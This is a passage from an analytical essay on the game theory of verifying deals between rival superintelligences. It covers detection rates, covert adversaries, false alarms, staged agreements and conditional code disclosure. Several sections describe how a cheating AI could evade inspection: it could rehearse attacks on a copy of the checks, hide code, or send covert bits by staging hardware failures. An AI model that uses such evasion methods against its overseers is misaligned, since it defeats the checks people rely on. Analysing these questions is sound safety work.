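These figures assume that Fund 2 still gets 1 if it refuses. If refusing led to a war worth −48 to Fund 2 on average, the threshold at *L* = 98 would fall from 0.99 to 0.5. So two superintelligences on the brink of war could reasonably accept a deal that they should refuse if they could safely ignore each other.

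The value of *r* depends on both the inspection and what Fund 2 believed beforehand. Suppose Fund 2 thought Fund 1 was as likely to cheat as not, and the inspection passes every honest program but misses a share *m* of false ones. Once Fund 1 has passed, *r* is 1/(1 + *m*). An inspection that misses one false program in ten gives an *r* of 0.91. For an *r* of 0.99, the inspection can miss only about one in a hundred.

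### When cheating is worth the risk

Fund 1 chooses whether to cheat, and the inspection affects that choice. Honesty brings it 2. If it cheats, Fund 2 catches it with probability *d*, which leaves it with *c*, and otherwise it gets 3. Cheating is a losing bet when:

*dc* + 3(1 − *d*) < 2, or *d* > 1/(3 − *c*)

If Fund 2 discovers the false program before committing any money, it refuses the deal and *c* is 1. To deter cheating, the inspection then has to catch more than half of all cheats. With a penalty that lowered *c* to −97, a detection rate just above 1 per cent would be enough. A larger prize for cheating raises the detection rate needed. If an undetected cheat got 100 instead of 3 and *c* was still 1, Fund 2 would have to catch about 99 per cent of cheats.

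Deterrence can make a mediocre inspection much more useful. If half of all rivals cheated whatever their chance of being caught, an inspection that caught 60 per cent of them would raise *r* only to 0.71. But when *c* is 1, a 60 per cent chance of detection makes cheating a bad bet, so a rival that knows the odds should be honest, and *r* could be close to 1. Fund 2 would have to keep inspecting even though it expected to find nothing. It would also have to be right about how Fund 1 sees the odds, since Fund 1 might know a trick that reduces the real detection rate to 5 per cent.

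Most models of program games leave out false code. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* (Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman, 2010) comes closer to including it by making the players' information unreliable. Two players choose strategies and then talk. Each learns the other's strategy with probability *p* and otherwise learns nothing. A player using the strategy called "nice" cooperates only if they learn that the other player is also using it.

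If the two players learn independently, two nice players with the funds' payoffs each average:

2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² = 1 + *p*

A player who switches to plain defection gets 1, so being nice is better even if *p* is small.

Bachi and colleagues assume that nobody receives a false signal. If a defector can instead pass as nice in a share *x* of the cases in which its opponent learns something, the opponent cooperates with probability *px* and the defector averages 1 + 2*px*. This is more than 1 + *p* if *x* is above 1/2, the same threshold as in the inspection example. Enough false information therefore removes the reason to be nice, whereas missing information makes cooperation rarer.

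### Cheats who fear exposure

Cryptographers call an opponent that weighs the odds in this way a *covert adversary*. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, defines it as one that is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. They were designing ways for parties who distrust each other to compute something together from private data. Existing methods either assumed everyone would follow the rules, which gave weak protection, or could withstand any behaviour but were usually too slow to use.

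In one method, one party scrambles a program so that the other can run it without seeing the private data. The sender might scramble the wrong program, so it has to send two scrambled copies. The receiver picks one at random, makes the sender open it, and runs the other. If the sender has doctored one copy, the receiver has a 50 per cent chance of opening that copy. With ten copies, the receiver opens nine, and the chance rises to 90 per cent. The simplest version takes only about twice as much work as a method with no protection against cheating.

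The guarantee is that the honest party will probably notice cheating, but the cheating may still succeed. Aumann and Lindell give three definitions of security. Under two of them, a cheat can learn the other side's secrets even when caught. Under the strictest, a cheat that is caught learns nothing. For the funds, this stricter definition lowers *c*.

The 2026 design for AI data centres that combines a gateway with a sealed room also assumes a covert adversary. Inspectors need to detect only one violation to catch a state that is secretly breaking an AI treaty. If each violation has an independent 5 per cent chance of detection, the probability of catching at least one of 60 is 1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 95 per cent.

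This reasoning is weaker against a rival that can practise. Fund 1 could build a copy of the inspection system, secretly try a thousand attacks on it, and use only the one that always worked. The relevant detection rate is then the one for the best attack, which may be far below the average. Several layers of checks help, because one attack has to get past all of them. Random checks also help, because Fund 1 can't learn by practising which items Fund 2 will choose.

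A rival may also need to succeed only once. Inspectors have sixty chances to catch a rival that commits sixty small violations, but only one to catch an attack that wins a war in an hour. If Fund 2 finds out only after it has lost, it can't punish Fund 1. Fund 1 then keeps the full prize, so *c* is 3, and even certain detection doesn't deter it. To deter Fund 1, detection has to come while Fund 2 can still withhold something.

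Outsiders might impose a penalty instead. *Calling Out Cheaters* points out that, in the basic covert model, a victim can't prove to a judge that the other party cheated. It describes a method that gives the victim a certificate to publish as proof. A malicious party can't forge one to frame someone innocent. This could be a strong deterrent among many superintelligences that all want partners for future deals. The certificate is useless if there are only two and one has destroyed the other.

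### False alarms

Aumann and Lindell require that honest parties almost never wrongly accuse each other. Otherwise, a cheater could always blame a fault in the protocol. They also treat a permanent crash at a critical moment as suspicious, because an honest party's computer can save its work to disk, restart and continue.

Physical inspections can't avoid false alarms so easily. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Meta's published figures that a data centre with 200,000 AI chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. When a recorded result doesn't match its hash, the cause could be a cosmic ray, a bug in the checking software, or cheating, so a cheater can blame the mismatch on an innocent fault.

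Suppose one prover in 100 cheats, and a check flags 90 per cent of cheats and 5 per cent of honest provers. Out of 10,000 provers, it flags 90 cheats and 495 honest provers, so only 15 per cent of its alarms are real. If Fund 2 ended the agreement at the first alarm, it would usually punish an honest partner. If a second, independent check with the same error rates were run on the flagged provers, it would flag about 81 cheats and 25 honest provers, so 77 per cent of those flagged twice would be cheats.

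False alarms also limit how harsh the penalty can be, and so how far it can make up for weak detection. If an honest prover has a probability *f* of setting off a false alarm and being penalised as a cheat, its average payoff is 2(1 − *f*) + *fc*. This is better than staying out of the agreement, which is worth 1, only if *f* is below 1/(2 − *c*). When *c* is −97, honest agents will therefore join only if false alarms affect fewer than about 1 per cent of them.

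Before the agreement starts, two rivals could reduce the problem by measuring how often their equipment fails and deciding what each must disclose after an unexplained fault. They would also have to decide how forgiving to be. Fehrler reports an experiment in which people repeatedly played a dilemma with unreliable information about each other's moves. Cooperation was stable only if they could communicate before every round, which made them more lenient. In Filan's interview, Oesterheld asks how much a program should punish a partner that defects 5 per cent more often than it should, and says that game theory has no clear answer.

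### Small steps and single bets

A wrong decision costs less if the parties carry out the agreement in stages. Suppose the funds spend their $10,000 each in 20 rounds of $500, and Fund 2 stops cooperating as soon as Fund 1 cheats. Each round is worth a twentieth of the original payoffs. Fund 2 does worst if Fund 1 cheats immediately. It then gets 0 in the first round and 0.05 in each of the other 19, for a total of 0.95. Cooperating at the start pays when:

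2*r* + 0.95(1 − *r*) > 1, or *r* > 1/21

Fund 2 should therefore try cooperating even if it is only 5 per cent sure of Fund 1, whereas it needs to be 50 per cent sure when everything depends on one payment.

Fund 1 also has less reason to cheat. If it cheats in the first round, it gains 0.05 but loses 0.05 in each of the next 19. Cheating is profitable only in the last round. But if both funds expect cheating in round 20, they have no reason to cooperate in round 19, and so on back to the start. They can avoid this by using programs that bind them through the last round or by leaving the number of rounds uncertain.

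Honesty in small steps is poor evidence of honesty in large ones. A patient cheat would behave perfectly for 19 payments of $500 if the twentieth was worth $1 million. Rivals should therefore keep the steps similar in size, but this isn't always possible. Two superintelligences dividing a galaxy might have to settle everything at once. Even if they divided it gradually, each transfer could make the receiver stronger. If the receiver could seize the rest after the twelfth of twenty transfers, the other side would need a very high *r* before making that transfer.

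### Why an honest agent may hide its code

Fund 2 can usually raise *r* by seeing more of Fund 1's system, but even an honest Fund 1 may have good reasons to refuse. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) illustrates this with two countries close to war over a territory. The following numbers fit its model.

The territory is worth 1, and war costs each country 0.1. The defender has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it is strong and 30 per cent if it is weak. The challenger thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the defender is strong. The challenger does best by offering the defender 0.2 of the territory, which only a weak defender will accept. A strong defender fights, because war is worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to it. The challenger gets an average of 0.2 from that war, so fighting wastes 0.2 in total.

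A strong defender could prevent the war by letting inspectors confirm its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences. If the challenger then made a sneak attack that cost the defender 0.2, the defender would end up with 0.4, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

*Conditional disclosure* solves this problem. The defender shows everything, but only to a challenger whose program is committed to a fair division and to not exploiting the weak point. If the two divide the territory according to their chances in a war, a strong defender gets 0.7 and the challenger 0.3. Each is 0.1 better off than if they had fought. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, with such commitments, a version of Tennenholtz's theorem holds even when players have private information. The defender wouldn't need the condition if it could show its strength without its weak point, but DiGiovanni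 and Clifton note that this may be difficult for a neural network whose parts aren't cleanly divided.

The ability to disclose can do harm. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes a defender whose AI adviser can publicly prove whether the defender is strong or weak. The paper shows that the adviser will always reveal strength, so an attacker takes silence as a sign of weakness. The defender can then do worse on average than with no adviser, but could avoid this by committing the adviser to silence in advance. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) mentions a similar risk for agents that can pay to simulate each other. Simulation helps when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also make new threats possible.

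These models assume that whatever an agent discloses is true. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) acknowledges that an agent would still have to show that its behaviour is "actually governed by the source code that has been shared". It suggests that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's full code and report only what both sides' commitments allowed. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. This would protect secrets, but both agents would have to trust the box, and each would need evidence that the other's copy matched the original.

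### Hiding and finding

Superintelligences could probably make *r* high enough for almost any deal. They could examine designs far more thoroughly than human inspectors can and combine several checks. If three independent checks each miss a tenth of cheats, only one cheat in a thousand gets past all three. Starting from even odds, passing all three raises *r* to 0.999.

An honest prover can also make the inspector's job easier by using short programs and simple chips. One participant in an online discussion compared this to airport security, whose designers don't have to be cleverer than every traveller as long as smuggling something is harder than leaving it at home.

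The opposing view is that a superintelligence will be just as good at hiding things as its rival is at finding them. If there is a 1 per cent chance that Fund 1 knows a physical effect that defeats all of Fund 2's checks at once, then with three checks *r* drops from 0.999 to 0.989, slightly below what Fund 2 needs when *L* is 98. More checks of the same kind cannot raise *r* above 0.9901.

*Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* discusses a similar contest in evolution. The economist Robert Frank argued that animals invest more in detecting cheats when cheats do them more harm. By the same logic, they should invest more in cheating when they gain more from it, so the high payoff for defecting might favour deception. The usual payoffs don't clearly support this conclusion, because a successful cheat gains 1 compared with mutual cooperation while its victim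 loses 2, which gives the victim more reason to invest in detection than the cheat has to invest in deception.

Greater intelligence on both sides might not change the odds of detection. If those odds depended only on the ratio of the inspector's skill to the hider's, two equally skilled sides would stay evenly matched however capable they became. The detection rate would then be 50 per cent, and at that rate Fund 1 gains nothing from honesty when *c* is 1.

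The parties can also choose what they have to inspect, so the outcome doesn't depend only on skill. If they choose crude chips that Fund 2 can examine completely, Fund 1 gains little from being cleverer. The hider has a much greater advantage when the inspector has to search a whole planet for undeclared machines, or stop every secret message. Cankaya and colleagues call very small hidden channels "inherently offense-dominant", meaning they favour the attacker. They suggest that if Fund 1 stages hardware failures to send a message, the gateway could add fake ones to obscure it. Some bits might still get through, so Fund 2 would do better with agreements that a few secret bits can't ruin.
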